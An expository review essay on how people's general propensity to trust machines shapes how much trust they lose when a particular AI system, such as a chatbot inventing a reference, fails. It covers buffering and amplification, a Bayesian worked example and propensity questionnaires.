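# How general trust in technology shapes people's judgement of a particular AI failure

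## Trust propensity, trust in one system, and what it means to judge a failure

Trust propensity is a person's general, fairly stable readiness to trust, before knowing anything about the particular system or individual. Psychologists first studied it between people, as interpersonal trust propensity. Machine trust propensity is the same readiness directed at machines, automation or AI in general. Researchers disagree about how it affects a person's judgement when a particular machine fails.

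Suppose two people ask the same chatbot for articles on a medical question, and it lists one that does not exist. The first person deletes the reference and keeps using the chatbot, while the second stops using it. We can't tell from these reactions alone which person has more trust in technology generally. The first may have more, or may never have expected much of chatbots and so had little trust to lose. The second may have had a deadline that evening and a good library next door, or may have read an advertisement promising reliable references.

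### What "trust" means

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. This willingness is separate from action, because people can act as if they trust someone they distrust. For example, an employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because she knows a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her.

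That definition assumes a trustee that seems to act with a will of its own, which fits a colleague better than a pump controller. Lee and See therefore use a broader definition in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automated systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. They acknowledge that automation has no intentions of its own, though it reflects those of its designers.

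Some philosophers argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument, then turns to how people actually talk. In one study it cites, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". This ordinary usage is enough for studying the effect of a failure, because a failure lowers whatever people express when they rate their trust.

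Whether researchers define trust as a "willingness" or an "attitude" depends mostly on their research tradition. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, suggest that automation researchers prefer "attitude" because they borrowed from theories of technology acceptance, in which attitudes shape intentions, which shape behaviour. Both traditions distinguish trusting a system from using it.

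### Three layers of trust in a machine

Propensity is only one of several sources of a person's trust in one chatbot at one moment. In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 101 papers containing 127 studies in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. They sorted the variation in trust into three layers, which they call dispositional, situational and learned trust.

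Dispositional trust, which corresponds to machine trust propensity, is the trust a person brings to any machine. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model, in which this trust is relatively stable over time and varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of use. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) lists these as the task, the system's complexity, the user's workload, the perceived risks and the user's mood. Learned trust concerns the system itself. Yu and colleagues divide it into a part that comes from what a person has heard before using the system, such as its reputation or brand, and a part that grows and shrinks during use.

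Initial trust is trust in a particular system before using it, or after only a short introduction. It mixes propensity with whatever the person has picked up about that system, for example from recent news. Learned trust, in the narrower sense of trust formed by experiencing how a system performs, comes later. So a researcher who asks "How much do you trust this chatbot?" before the first prompt has measured initial trust.

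Prior knowledge alone can change how people react to a failure. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) put people in a simulated self-driving car and asked about their trust repeatedly during the drive. Trust fell after a malfunction, then recovered as the car kept driving without error. In a second experiment, the researchers told some people in advance why malfunctions occur and what the car would do in its safe mode, and these people's trust did not temporarily fall. The briefing changed what they knew about the car without changing their general disposition. The chatbot user who shrugged might have done so because they had read that chatbots sometimes invent references.

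Mayer and colleagues propose that people with a higher propensity to trust place more trust in someone they have no information about yet. Lee and See add that a predisposition to trust matters most in ambiguous situations and matters less as a relationship goes on. Both claims come from research on trust between people, and Lee and See noted in 2004 that very little work had tested such influences with automation. If these claims carry over to machines, a person's propensity should affect their judgement of a failure on the first day more than their judgement of the same failure after a year of daily use.

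### What a failure can change

"Losing trust" after a failure can mean a change in any of five things. Rated trust is the number a person gives when asked how much they trust the system. Perceived reliability is the person's estimate of how often the system gets things right, which for the chatbot might be the share of its references that exist. Attribution is the person's explanation of what caused the failure, whether the system itself, an obscure question, or the user's own careless prompt. Perceived severity is how bad the failure seems, and a false reference caught at the desk is less serious than one that has reached a patient's file. Later reliance is how much the person actually depends on the system the next time.

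Lee and See give a reason to expect perceived reliability, trust and reliance to diverge. They borrow from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived reliability is a belief, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other factors affect every link. A user may think much less of a chatbot's references but keep asking for them because searching by hand would take an evening. Another may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but not have the time to switch it on. Operators who trust their own ability more than the machine also tend to take over manually.

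There is fairly strong evidence of a gap between how much people trust a system and how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Many programmers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but adopt them anyway, according to Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticises software researchers for treating the rate at which programmers accept generated code as a measure of trust. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less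 than human ones, but shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either.

So the user who closed the window may have lost no more trust than the user who shrugged. Researchers can't compare the two users' loss of trust if they record only whether people keep using a system.

How people explain a failure affects how much else they stop trusting. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which includes whether the system seems sincere, and they note that chatbots have a reputation for "lying" because they produce false statements. Someone who sees the invented article as a technical fault might stop relying on the chatbot for references but still use it to edit letters, while someone who sees it as a lie has reason to doubt everything else in the answer. Operators of industrial systems can limit their distrust to the part that failed.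 In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

Even rated trust has parts that respond differently. One of these experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant and asked participants to rate separately what the system achieved, how it worked and what it was for. Changes in the plant's performance mainly affected ratings of what it achieved, while the presence or absence of a fault had its largest effect on ratings of how it worked. A single question about trust would have combined these effects.

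All of this assumes that the person notices the failure. A false reference looks like a true one until somebody looks it up. Lee and See observe that people may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. But they also cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. We therefore can't safely assume that trusting people miss more errors. Experiments that show everyone the same error avoid this problem, but they leave out the step of noticing it, which matters in ordinary use.

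### Starting higher, ending higher and falling further

Three claims about trusting people are easily confused: that they start with more trust in a system, that they still have more trust in it after it fails, and that the failure lowers their trust by a different amount than it lowers other people's. Only the last claim is about moderation, which means that the size of a failure's effect depends on another variable, here trust propensity. The moderation is called buffering if people with higher propensity lose less trust than others, and amplification if they lose more.

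In a hypothetical example of the difference, a trusting person and a wary one each rate the chatbot from 0 to 10, before and after it makes up a source.

| Pattern | Trusting person | Wary person | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal drops, no moderation | 8 → 6 | 5 → 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Buffering | 8 → 7 | 5 → 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Amplification | 8 → 5 | 5 → 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Strong amplification | 8 → 3 | 5 → 4 | 3 | −1 |

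The trusting person starts with more trust in every row and ends with more in all but the last. In the amplification row, she loses three times as much trust as the wary person and still reports more. Finding higher trust among trusting people after an error is therefore compatible with buffering, amplification or no moderation. The gap after the failure equals the gap before it minus the difference between the two drops, so the drops can't be calculated from the final gap alone.

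The interpretation also depends on whether the loss of trust is measured in points or as a proportion. In the top row, both people lose two points, but the trusting person loses a quarter of her trust and the wary person loses two fifths, so the same numbers would count as buffering if measured as proportions. A person who starts near the bottom of a scale also has few points to lose.

Factors other than trust propensity also commonly moderate how much a system's errors affect trust. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

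Theories of trust claim that propensity affects both the level of trust and how strongly other factors influence it. Mayer and colleagues propose that trusting people give more trust to strangers. Elsewhere in the same article, they suggest that propensity can also change how strongly a trustee's perceived qualities affect trust. They give the example of a manager who is able, and generous towards one employee, but whose integrity is doubtful. Because the evidence is mixed, whether that employee trusts the manager depends partly on the employee's propensity. Lee and See likewise write that propensity influences both the initial level of trust and how people interpret new information. A failure is new information, so it is at least plausible that propensity moderates its effect on trust, but neither statement is enough to predict whether a trusting person would lose more trust or less.

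People can also come to differ in how much they trust a system without reacting differently to any failure. Lee and See describe how a small difference in predisposition might lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to work by hand. The first sees it perform well and comes to trust it more. The second may get no such evidence, since the performance of some kinds of automation, such as a pump controller, can be observed only when they are in use. After some months, the two operators differ widely in learned trust because only the first has seen the automation work.

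### One failure, or a steady rate of errors

Experimenters create failures in two main ways. Some let a system work properly and then make it fail once where participants can see it, as Kraus et al. did by staging a malfunction halfway through the drive. Others have participants work with a system that makes errors at a steady rate.

In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu and colleagues did the latter with 21 participants, who inspected drinking glasses with the help of a warning light. After each glass, participants learned whether it was faulty and rated their trust in the light from 1 to 7. The light was always right in the first of four 30-glass blocks, and right 90, 80 or 70% of the time in the others, in random order. In each block trust fluctuated and then settled, and average trust over the last five glasses closely followed the light's accuracy. Errors lowered trust more than correct warnings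 raised it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports the same result from an experiment in which 75 people made 40 choices in a picture-recognition task with advice from an automated aid.

A final rating in such an experiment mostly reflects what people have learned about the error rate. It is a poor measure of how much any one error lowered their trust. Measuring that requires ratings just before and just after the error. Yu and colleagues collected those ratings, but they also rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This works for comparing the four lights, but it hides differences in how far people's ratings fell, which matter for propensity. Someone whose ratings ranged from 7 down to 5 and someone whose ratings ranged from 7 down to 1 both end up with a range from 0 to 1.

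In both kinds of experiment, the measured loss of trust can depend on when the failure occurs and when trust is rated. Yu and colleagues found that trust changes more slowly as people become familiar with a system, so the same error may reduce trust less late in a session than early on. Lee and See report that a fault's effect on trust is largest at first and then fades exponentially. A rating taken immediately after a failure will therefore show a larger drop than one taken at the end of the session, if the system has worked well in between.

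Lee and See also separate acute failures, after which a system returns to its earlier performance, from chronic ones, which are lasting defects such as a software bug. Trust falls and then recovers after an acute failure, but with a chronic one it keeps falling until people understand the fault and learn to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable results can hurt trust more than a large but constant one. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent one source cannot yet tell which kind of failure it was. A user who thinks it was a slip will adjust their trust by a different amount than one who thinks the chatbot does this regularly, and both may be reasoning sensibly from what they have seen.

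## Why a trusting person might forgive a failure more, or less

The arguments for buffering and for amplification predate chatbots and come from research on how loyal customers and committed employees react when an organisation lets them down. Grégoire and Fisher (2006), in *The effects of relationship quality on customer retaliation*, call the two possibilities "love is blind" and "love becomes hate". A loyal customer may make excuses for the firm and want less revenge than a casual customer would, or may feel betrayed and want more.

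### Excusing the failure

People assimilate information when they interpret it to fit what they already believe, so assimilation predicts that general trust will buffer the loss of trust after a failure. Suppose a trusting user can't find an article that a chatbot listed. The article may not exist, but it may also be in a database she can't search, or have a slightly different title. She expected a real article, so she leans towards the innocent explanations and sees a minor slip, or no failure at all. A wary user concludes at once that the chatbot made the article up, and loses more trust.

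Grégoire and Fisher describe two stages of this bias. Customers who feel close to a firm overlook or underweight information that clashes with their good opinion of it. When they do take it in, they let it affect fewer of their other judgements. Lee and See add that people interpret new behaviour through old ideas without always noticing, and link this habit to overloaded attention. If so, a user who checks references in a hurry should excuse more than one who has plenty of time.

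Assimilation requires a failure that people can interpret in different ways. A missing article allows many interpretations, but it is hard to see a chatbot's wrong answer to 7 × 8 as anything but a mistake. Some experimenters deliberately remove this ambiguity by telling participants after every answer whether the system was right, so their studies may find little assimilation even if it is common in ordinary use.

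Loyal customers also have a motive for leniency. Grégoire and Fisher argue that customers who punish a firm they identify with can damage their own self-esteem and sense of identity. This argument probably applies poorly to people with a high propensity to trust machines, because trusting technology in general gives them no particular stake in one chatbot.

### Expecting more and feeling let down

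The same high expectation could also make a trusting user less forgiving. A user who was sure that every reference would be real is startled by a false one, whereas a user who expected one in five to be false sees roughly what he expected. Expectation violation therefore predicts amplification, in which the trusting user loses more trust because he has more to revise. The effect should be strongest in people who hold the perfect automation schema, the belief that automated systems perform almost flawlessly, and who regard a system that errs as useless.

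An unmet expectation can also hurt because people feel they were owed what they expected. Morrison and Robinson (1997), in *When employees feel betrayed*, use "violation" for the anger and betrayal that employees often feel when they believe their organisation has failed to meet an obligation. Two employees might each think a bonus is 90% likely, one because the firm had a good year and the other because her manager promised it. If neither gets a bonus, their predictions were equally wrong, but only the employee who was promised one has grounds to feel betrayed.

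Grégoire and Fisher cite Robinson's 1996 work on broken promises between employers and employees in support of two opposing ideas. The first is that people who trust a firm experience its failure as betrayal. The second is that people who think well of a firm interpret a failure in a way that preserves their good opinion.

The best-known evidence for amplification outside technology comes from two field studies in Brockner, Tyler and Cooperschneider (1992), *The Influence of Prior Commitment to an Institution*. One followed employees who had kept their jobs through a round of layoffs, and the other followed citizens who had dealt with the police, courts or other legal authorities. In both studies, people reacted most negatively when they had been highly committed to the institution and felt it had treated them unfairly.

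This result doesn't rule out assimilation, because each person judged fairness for themselves. A committed employee who gave the firm the benefit of the doubt would have called the layoffs fair, and so would not have been counted as feeling mistreated. The committed people who did feel mistreated may be those who could no longer excuse the firm. Researchers would need to expose everyone to the same event to show that commitment amplifies the effect of a bad event, rather than the effect of an event the person already regards as unfair.

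In later research on customers, *Customer betrayal and retaliation* identifies betrayal as a key reason loyal customers try to punish a firm even when they gain nothing by it. Those customers had experienced a service failure and then a poor attempt to put it right. A single false reference that the chatbot corrects as soon as the user objects is a much milder provocation.

Anger and withdrawal also change differently over time. *When Your Best Customers Become Your Worst Enemies* (2014) reports that among customers who had complained publicly online, the desire for revenge decreased while the desire to avoid the firm increased. A researcher who measured only anger could conclude that these customers were getting over the failure. Similarly, a chatbot user might no longer mind the false reference but never open the program again.

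It's less clear that people can feel betrayed by software. Lee and See point out that loyalty and benevolence, which are central to trust between people, depend on intentions that automation lacks. But they note that people may attribute motives to machines with human characteristics such as speech. People are probably more likely to feel betrayed by a chatbot that converses and apologises than by a pump controller. They can also feel betrayed by the company behind the chatbot, especially if it advertised reliable references.

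### Who or what gets the blame

Grégoire and Fisher try to reconcile the two predictions through attribution. They propose that loyal customers are more lenient than others when they think the firm had little control over the failure, and more vengeful when they think the firm could have prevented it.

To test this, they asked MBA students to recall a time when a shop or service provider had treated them badly, and analysed 101 responses. Participants rated how much the firm was to blame, how much they had wanted to punish it, and how good their relationship with it had been beforehand. The relationship rating combined trust, satisfaction, commitment and identification with the firm. In the results below, desire for revenge is standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. "Strong" relationships and "high" blame are one standard deviation above their averages,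 and "weak" relationships and "low" blame are one standard deviation below.

| | Weak relationship | Strong relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Low blame | 0.247 | −0.549 |
| High blame | 0.053 | 0.249 |

Among customers who put less blame on the firm, those with a strong relationship wanted much less revenge than those with a weaker one. Among customers who blamed the firm more, those with a strong relationship wanted slightly more revenge, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the study clearly supports "love is blind" but gives little support to "love becomes hate". Grégoire and Fisher suggest that few participants cared enough about the firm to feel betrayed, as only eight scored above the midpoint on identification with it.

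The study is also limited as evidence about trust drops because it measured desire for revenge, and participants rated their earlier relationship from memory, on average almost a year after the incident. Nearly all (94%) had complained and remained dissatisfied, so the sample left out customers who had readily forgiven. Few participants reported really low blame. The average blame rating was 5.7 on a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.35, which puts the "low blame" customers at about 4.3, still slightly above the midpoint.

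For a chatbot, the argument is that a user who notices a false reference looks for a cause. If she decides that the chatbot invents sources, she has learned something about how it will answer other questions. If she decides that her question was too obscure, or that she mistyped a name, she has learned much less. Blaming the task or the user therefore protects trust in the system.

People's propensity to trust technology may affect how they explain a failure. In Grégoire and Fisher's data, customers with stronger relationships with a firm tended to think it had less control over the failure. Or propensity may affect how severely people react, even when they agree that the system is at fault. If trusting people are more forgiving only because they choose kinder explanations, giving everyone the same explanation should remove the difference between trusting and wary people. Some difference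 will remain if they also react differently to the same explanation.

People may assign blame differently when their partner is a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The controller was the same in both cases, but trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants thought it was a machine. The experimenters suggest this is because people working with automation see the final responsibility as their own, whereas people working with a colleague see it as shared. Users who think this way might blame themselves for not checking a reference, which would protect the chatbot's reputation.

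### When experience takes over

As Lee and See point out, propensity matters less as a relationship goes on. A new user relies on it because they have nothing else to go on. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes that people use general beliefs about machines in place of information about a particular system until they get that information. After that, trust depends on how trustworthy the system seems, as Li and colleagues note of trust between people. Both buffering and amplification should therefore weaken over time.

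However, the Air Force paper, like Lee and See, also predicts that general beliefs will affect how people interpret new information, and that effect need not fade. A user who excuses the first false reference can also excuse the fiftieth, and she will then judge her experience more favourably than someone else would judge the same experience.

Lee and See raise another possibility, that trusting people are better judges of what to trust. They cite research in which people who were more inclined to trust others were no more gullible, and predicted other people's trustworthiness more accurately. In several studies of automation, some people's trust changed substantially when a system's capability changed, while other people's trust hardly changed. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that the people whose trust changed substantially may be the more trusting ones. If they're right,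 trusting people should lose more trust when a system really gets worse and gain more when it improves.

### A worked example

Some simple mathematics shows why "high trust" alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a person expects a share m of the chatbot's references to be real, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already checked n of them. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use this model as a benchmark for how people should learn about an AI system. It treats a prior belief as a tally of imagined past successes and failures, nm successes out of n. New results simply join the tally. After c real references and f false ones, the expected share is

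(nm + c) / (n + c + f).

After a single false reference this becomes nm/(n + 1), so the belief has dropped by

m − nm/(n + 1) = m/(n + 1).

| Expected share m | Firmness n | Belief after one failure | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.818 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.455 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.891 | 0.009 |

After a failure, a user's expectation drops more if it was higher and less if it was firmer (had a larger n). For example, a trusting user who expects 0.9 has a larger drop than a wary user who expects 0.5 with an n of 10 if the trusting user's own n is below about 19, and a smaller drop if it is above. Both users are updating correctly, without bias or hurt feelings.

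Here too, it matters whether the drop is measured in points or as a proportion. As a share of the starting belief, the drop is 1/(n + 1) whatever the value of m. Both users with an n of 10 therefore lose 9%, and the amplification disappears on this measure.

The same formula explains why one failure can outweigh one success. A real reference raises the belief by (1 − m)/(n + 1), so for someone whose belief starts at 0.9, a failure moves it nine times as far as a success. Yu and colleagues found that a warning light's errors lowered trust more than its correct warnings raised it. People who expected the light to be right would show some of that asymmetry even without being especially sensitive to bad news.

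The formula also implies that the effect of initial trust fades with experience. Suppose each of the two users with an n of 10 checks another 90 references, of which 72 are real. The trusting user's belief moves to 0.81 and the wary user's to 0.77, each now with the weight of 100 observations. At the start, one failure would have lowered the trusting user's belief by 0.036 more than the wary user's. The next failure lowers it by only 0.0004 more.

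Researchers can estimate both numbers before anything goes wrong. Biswas and colleagues asked 240 people how likely an AI system was to answer the next question correctly, then what they would believe after a correct answer and after an incorrect one. In the model, the gap between those last two answers equals 1/(n + 1), so someone who would say 91% after a success and 82% after a failure has a gap of 9 points and an n of about 10. Participants answered these questions before each of three tasks, which produced 720 sets of answers. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis, used individual estimates of n for only 440 of them, and many of the others were not coherent enough.

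In the original experiment, people with higher machine trust propensity gave higher initial estimates of the AI's accuracy. Propensity therefore goes with a higher m, which by itself would produce amplification. The direction of the overall effect then depends on whether propensity also goes with a higher n. Lee and See review a psychological tradition that regards propensity as a generalisation from many varied experiences, and a belief based on so much experience could be very firm. But they also review evidence that trust is fragile when it is based on the category someone belongs to rather than on their performance. A person who trusts a new chatbot just because it's a computer may have a high m and a low n, and would then lose a lot of trust after one mistake.

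### What the formula leaves out

People's reports fit the formula only loosely. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten questions in each task. After each question, they saw whether the AI was right and then gave a new estimate of its accuracy. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required.

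The reanalysis shows that this average combines two kinds of response. After 67.3% of the questions, participants didn't change their estimate at all. When they did change it, the changes were on average close to the size the formula required. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people are nearly perfect learners once they respond, because this comparison includes only the occasions when participants changed their estimate. People may also change their minds slightly without bothering to report it.

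The average drop in trust after a failure can hide differences between trusting and wary people. Suppose 20% of trusting people lower their rating by 20 points after a failure, and 40% of wary people lower theirs by 10. Both groups lose 4 points on average, so general trust appears to make no difference, even though trusting people are less likely to react and react more strongly when they do. In the reanalysis, propensity to trust didn't predict whose estimates stayed flat throughout a task, which is some evidence against the idea that trusting people ignore feedback.

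The further the result was from what participants expected, the more likely they were to change their estimate of the AI, as expectation violation would predict. But for a given level of surprise, participants who already thought highly of the AI were less likely to change their estimate. After a failure, these tendencies have opposite effects, because a higher opinion of the AI also makes the failure more surprising. Participants also changed their estimates more often after failures than after equally surprising successes. Biswas and colleagues note that this could reflect sensitivity to failures, but it could also be because participants used the rating scale coarsely or had little room to raise ratings that were already near the top.

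With a small change, the formula can account for extra sensitivity to failures. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses a similar tally to describe a person's trust in a robot, but gives successes and failures separate weights. If a failure counts as w observations instead of one, the drop in trust becomes mw/(n + w). For the user with an m of 0.9 and an n of 10, counting a failure three times increases the drop from 0.082 to 0.208.

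The same weight, w, can represent both biased reading and blame. A trusting user who half excuses the false reference might count it as half a failure. Her belief then drops by 0.043, almost the same as the wary user's drop of 0.045 from counting it in full. Her leniency roughly offsets the larger drop that her higher expectation would otherwise cause. If she blames the failure entirely on her own typing, w is zero and her belief doesn't change.

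Betrayal is harder to fit into the formula. A user who feels deceived might treat one false reference as if it were many, which would raise w. Or she might no longer want to depend on the chatbot, even though her estimate of how many references are real hasn't changed. The formula would miss this loss of trust because it measures only perceived reliability. It also ignores how severe the failure is.

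### How to tell the explanations apart

There are several possible explanations whether trusting people lose more trust after a failure or less. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the failure or ask additional questions.

| Explanation | What to vary or ask | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Use an ambiguous failure and an undeniable one | Buffering appears mainly with the ambiguous failure |
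| Firm prior belief | Compare reactions to successes and to failures | Trusting people change their estimates less than the formula predicts for an n of 10, in both directions |
| Surprise | Ask for expected accuracy just before the failure | Amplification disappears among people with the same expectation and equal firmness |
| Betrayal | Promise accuracy to some participants, keep expected accuracy equal, and ask about anger | Trusting people lose more when the failure breaks a promise |
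| Attribution | Give some participants a convincing cause and let others find their own | Trusting and wary people differ less when they accept the same cause |
| Fading | Stage the same failure on the first day and after long use | Propensity changes the drop less after long use |
| Better judgement | Use one system that gets worse and one that improves | Trusting people adjust further in both cases, in line with the systems' real performance |

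Some of these tests interfere with each other, because telling participants what caused a failure can also change what they expect next time. The briefing that prevented a loss of trust in Kraus et al.'s simulated car may have made the malfunction less surprising, or it may have given people a harmless explanation for it. To separate these effects, researchers would need to ask participants beforehand how often they expected a malfunction and afterwards what they thought had caused it.

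The order of questions can also affect people's answers. If people rate their trust before explaining the failure, they may choose an explanation that justifies the rating. Asking about the cause first avoids this, but prompts people to look for excuses or culprits they might not otherwise have considered.

Even a finding of no moderation needs this kind of follow-up. In the worked example, the trusting user partly excuses an ambiguous failure and loses almost exactly as much trust as the wary user, so a study would find no moderation. If the experimenter then makes the failure so clear that the trusting user stops excusing it, her drop should grow to 0.082, while the wary user's stays at 0.045.

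## How trust propensity is measured

Researchers measure trust propensity with questionnaires. People rate how much they agree with general statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researcher averages their answers. To learn whether propensity affects people's reaction to a chatbot's false reference, a researcher needs a score for how readily those people trust machines in general. Many popular questionnaires measure something else, such as trust in strangers or in one particular system.

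The answers to different statements should also agree with each other if they all reflect the same tendency. The usual index of this consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements whose answers have an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In their meta-analysis of questionnaires about trust in automation, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also warn that an alpha above 0.95, or even above 0.9, suggests that the statements repeat each other. Adding statements raises alpha even when the statements get no better. If the average correlation between statements is 0.3, four statements have an alpha of 0.63 and fourteen have an alpha of 0.86.

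### Questionnaires about people

Patent and Searle (2019), in *Qualitative meta-analysis of propensity to trust measurement*, found 26 questionnaires on interpersonal trust propensity that had been used in 179 studies. The average alpha was 0.78, but individual values ranged from 0.40 to 0.97.

The questionnaire by Schoorman, Mayer and Davis is one of the two that management researchers use most, but it is also among the least internally consistent, with an average alpha of 0.65. Its eight items, which Mayer and Davis used in a 1999 study of employees' trust in top management, include "Most adults are competent at their jobs", "One should be very cautious with strangers", and statements about the honesty of salespeople, experts and repairers. With eight items, an alpha of 0.65 implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.19. This isn't surprising, since a person can think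 well of experts and badly of salespeople.

In 2002, McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar published four short questionnaires for research on online shopping. Three measure the beliefs that people are benevolent, honest and competent. The fourth measures "trusting stance", a policy of trusting people regardless of what one believes about them. It has only three items but an average alpha of 0.91, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.77. Razin and Feigh consider anything above 0.50 a sign of possible redundancy, and two of the three items do mean almost the same thing, that the person trusts others until they give a reason not to.

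A questionnaire about trust in people is not a good substitute for one about trust in machines. In *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) measured the propensity to trust machines and the propensity to trust people in 669 British adults. The correlation was 0.45, which means the two share only about a fifth of their variance. Enthusiasm about technology was associated with the propensity to trust machines but not with the propensity to trust people.

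### Questionnaires about machines

Merritt and colleagues published a six-item scale of the propensity to trust machines in 2013. One item is "My tendency to trust machines is high", and another, scored in reverse, is "For the most part, I distrust machines". The scale is short and clearly about machines in general, but five of its six items contain the word "trust" or "distrust". Patent and Searle advise against using the word because repeating it makes answers more alike without adding much information. Scholz and colleagues tested six similarly direct statements about "automated technological systems", found that a single underlying factor fitted the answers poorly, and left the statements out of their own scale.

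The PTT-A scale (propensity to trust in automated technology) began with 609 items from 52 existing questionnaires. Its developers concluded that many of these didn't measure trust. Some were about enjoying a system, for example. They sorted the rest by topic, had four experts rate them and tested 47 on participants, including "Automated technological systems are very capable". The final version has 14 items, and a shorter one has six. Both cover the three beliefs in McKnight's set, applied to machines, and the trusting stance.

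Some items ask whether machines are benevolent or honest, and participants thought that about 35% of such items couldn't properly be answered for technology. Scholz and colleagues kept these items because participants' answers to them followed the same pattern as their answers to the others. All four parts were closely related, with a typical correlation of 0.78, which supports combining them into one score.

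### Questionnaires about AI

Researchers have recently tested several questionnaires on AI, but most of these measure trust in a particular system. The most popular is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Its 12 items are statements such as "The system is dependable". In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found the scale valid and reliable for a range of AI applications and developed a shorter version. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, however, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that a single score described the answers badly, while separate scores for trust (seven items) and distrust (five items) worked acceptably. A failure might therefore make people more suspicious of a system without lowering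 their trust by the same amount, and a combined score would hide this.

The 11-item Trust in AI Scale also names a system, as in the item "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable" from *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026). The scale gives one score for how well participants think the system functions and another for "human-like trust", which combines benevolence and integrity. Both scores were highly consistent, with alphas of 0.95 and 0.94. The researchers tried to separate benevolence from integrity, but the two correlated at 0.966, so participants hardly distinguished a well-meaning AI from an honest one.

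Other questionnaires measure trust in a class of AI systems. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces one for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its two components were clearly related but distinct, much like the emotional and reasoned sides of trust between colleagues. The scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) was developed from 63 items in six earlier questionnaires, some about people and some about machines, and from interviews about people's experiences with generative AI. Both scales measure something broader than an opinion of one chatbot, though the difference may be small for someone who has only used one.

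| Questionnaire | Items | About | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoorman, Mayer and Davis | 8 | People | "Most adults are competent at their jobs" |
| McKnight's trusting stance | 3 | People one has just met | "I generally give people the benefit of the doubt" |
| Merritt's machine scale | 6 | Machines | "My tendency to trust machines is high" |
| PTT-A | 14 or 6 | Automated technology | "Automated technological systems are very capable" (from the trial version) |
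| Trust between People and Automation | 12 | One system | "The system is dependable" |
| Trust in AI Scale | 11 | One named AI system | "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable" |

Small wording changes can turn a questionnaire about propensity into one about a particular system. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had 30 people judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans from each of four planning programs. One program was always right, and the other three, which used a language model, were right half the time. After each program, they answered Merritt's six items with the program's name in place of "machines", as in "My tendency to trust Planner A is high". Answers to four of the six items differed significantly between programs.

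A person's general readiness to trust machines is unlikely to rise and fall several times in one sitting. The reworded items measured learned trust, though Chen and colleagues described the result as a general attitude towards AI planners. If they had used these scores as "propensity" to predict how far trust fell after a wrong plan, they would have been predicting the loss of trust partly from itself. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword the trust questionnaires they use, and say that researchers rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

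### "Until there is a reason not to"

The first item on Merritt's scale is "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to." McKnight's measure of trusting stance includes almost the same item about people, and a 2011 questionnaire by McKnight includes a version about technology.

A chatbot that invents an article has given its user a reason not to trust it. Agreement with the item therefore describes the user's trust up to that point, but not how the user responds to the error. Two people who strongly agree get the same score, but one may stop trusting the chatbot at the first false reference, while the other may think that only a long run of errors is a reason to stop.

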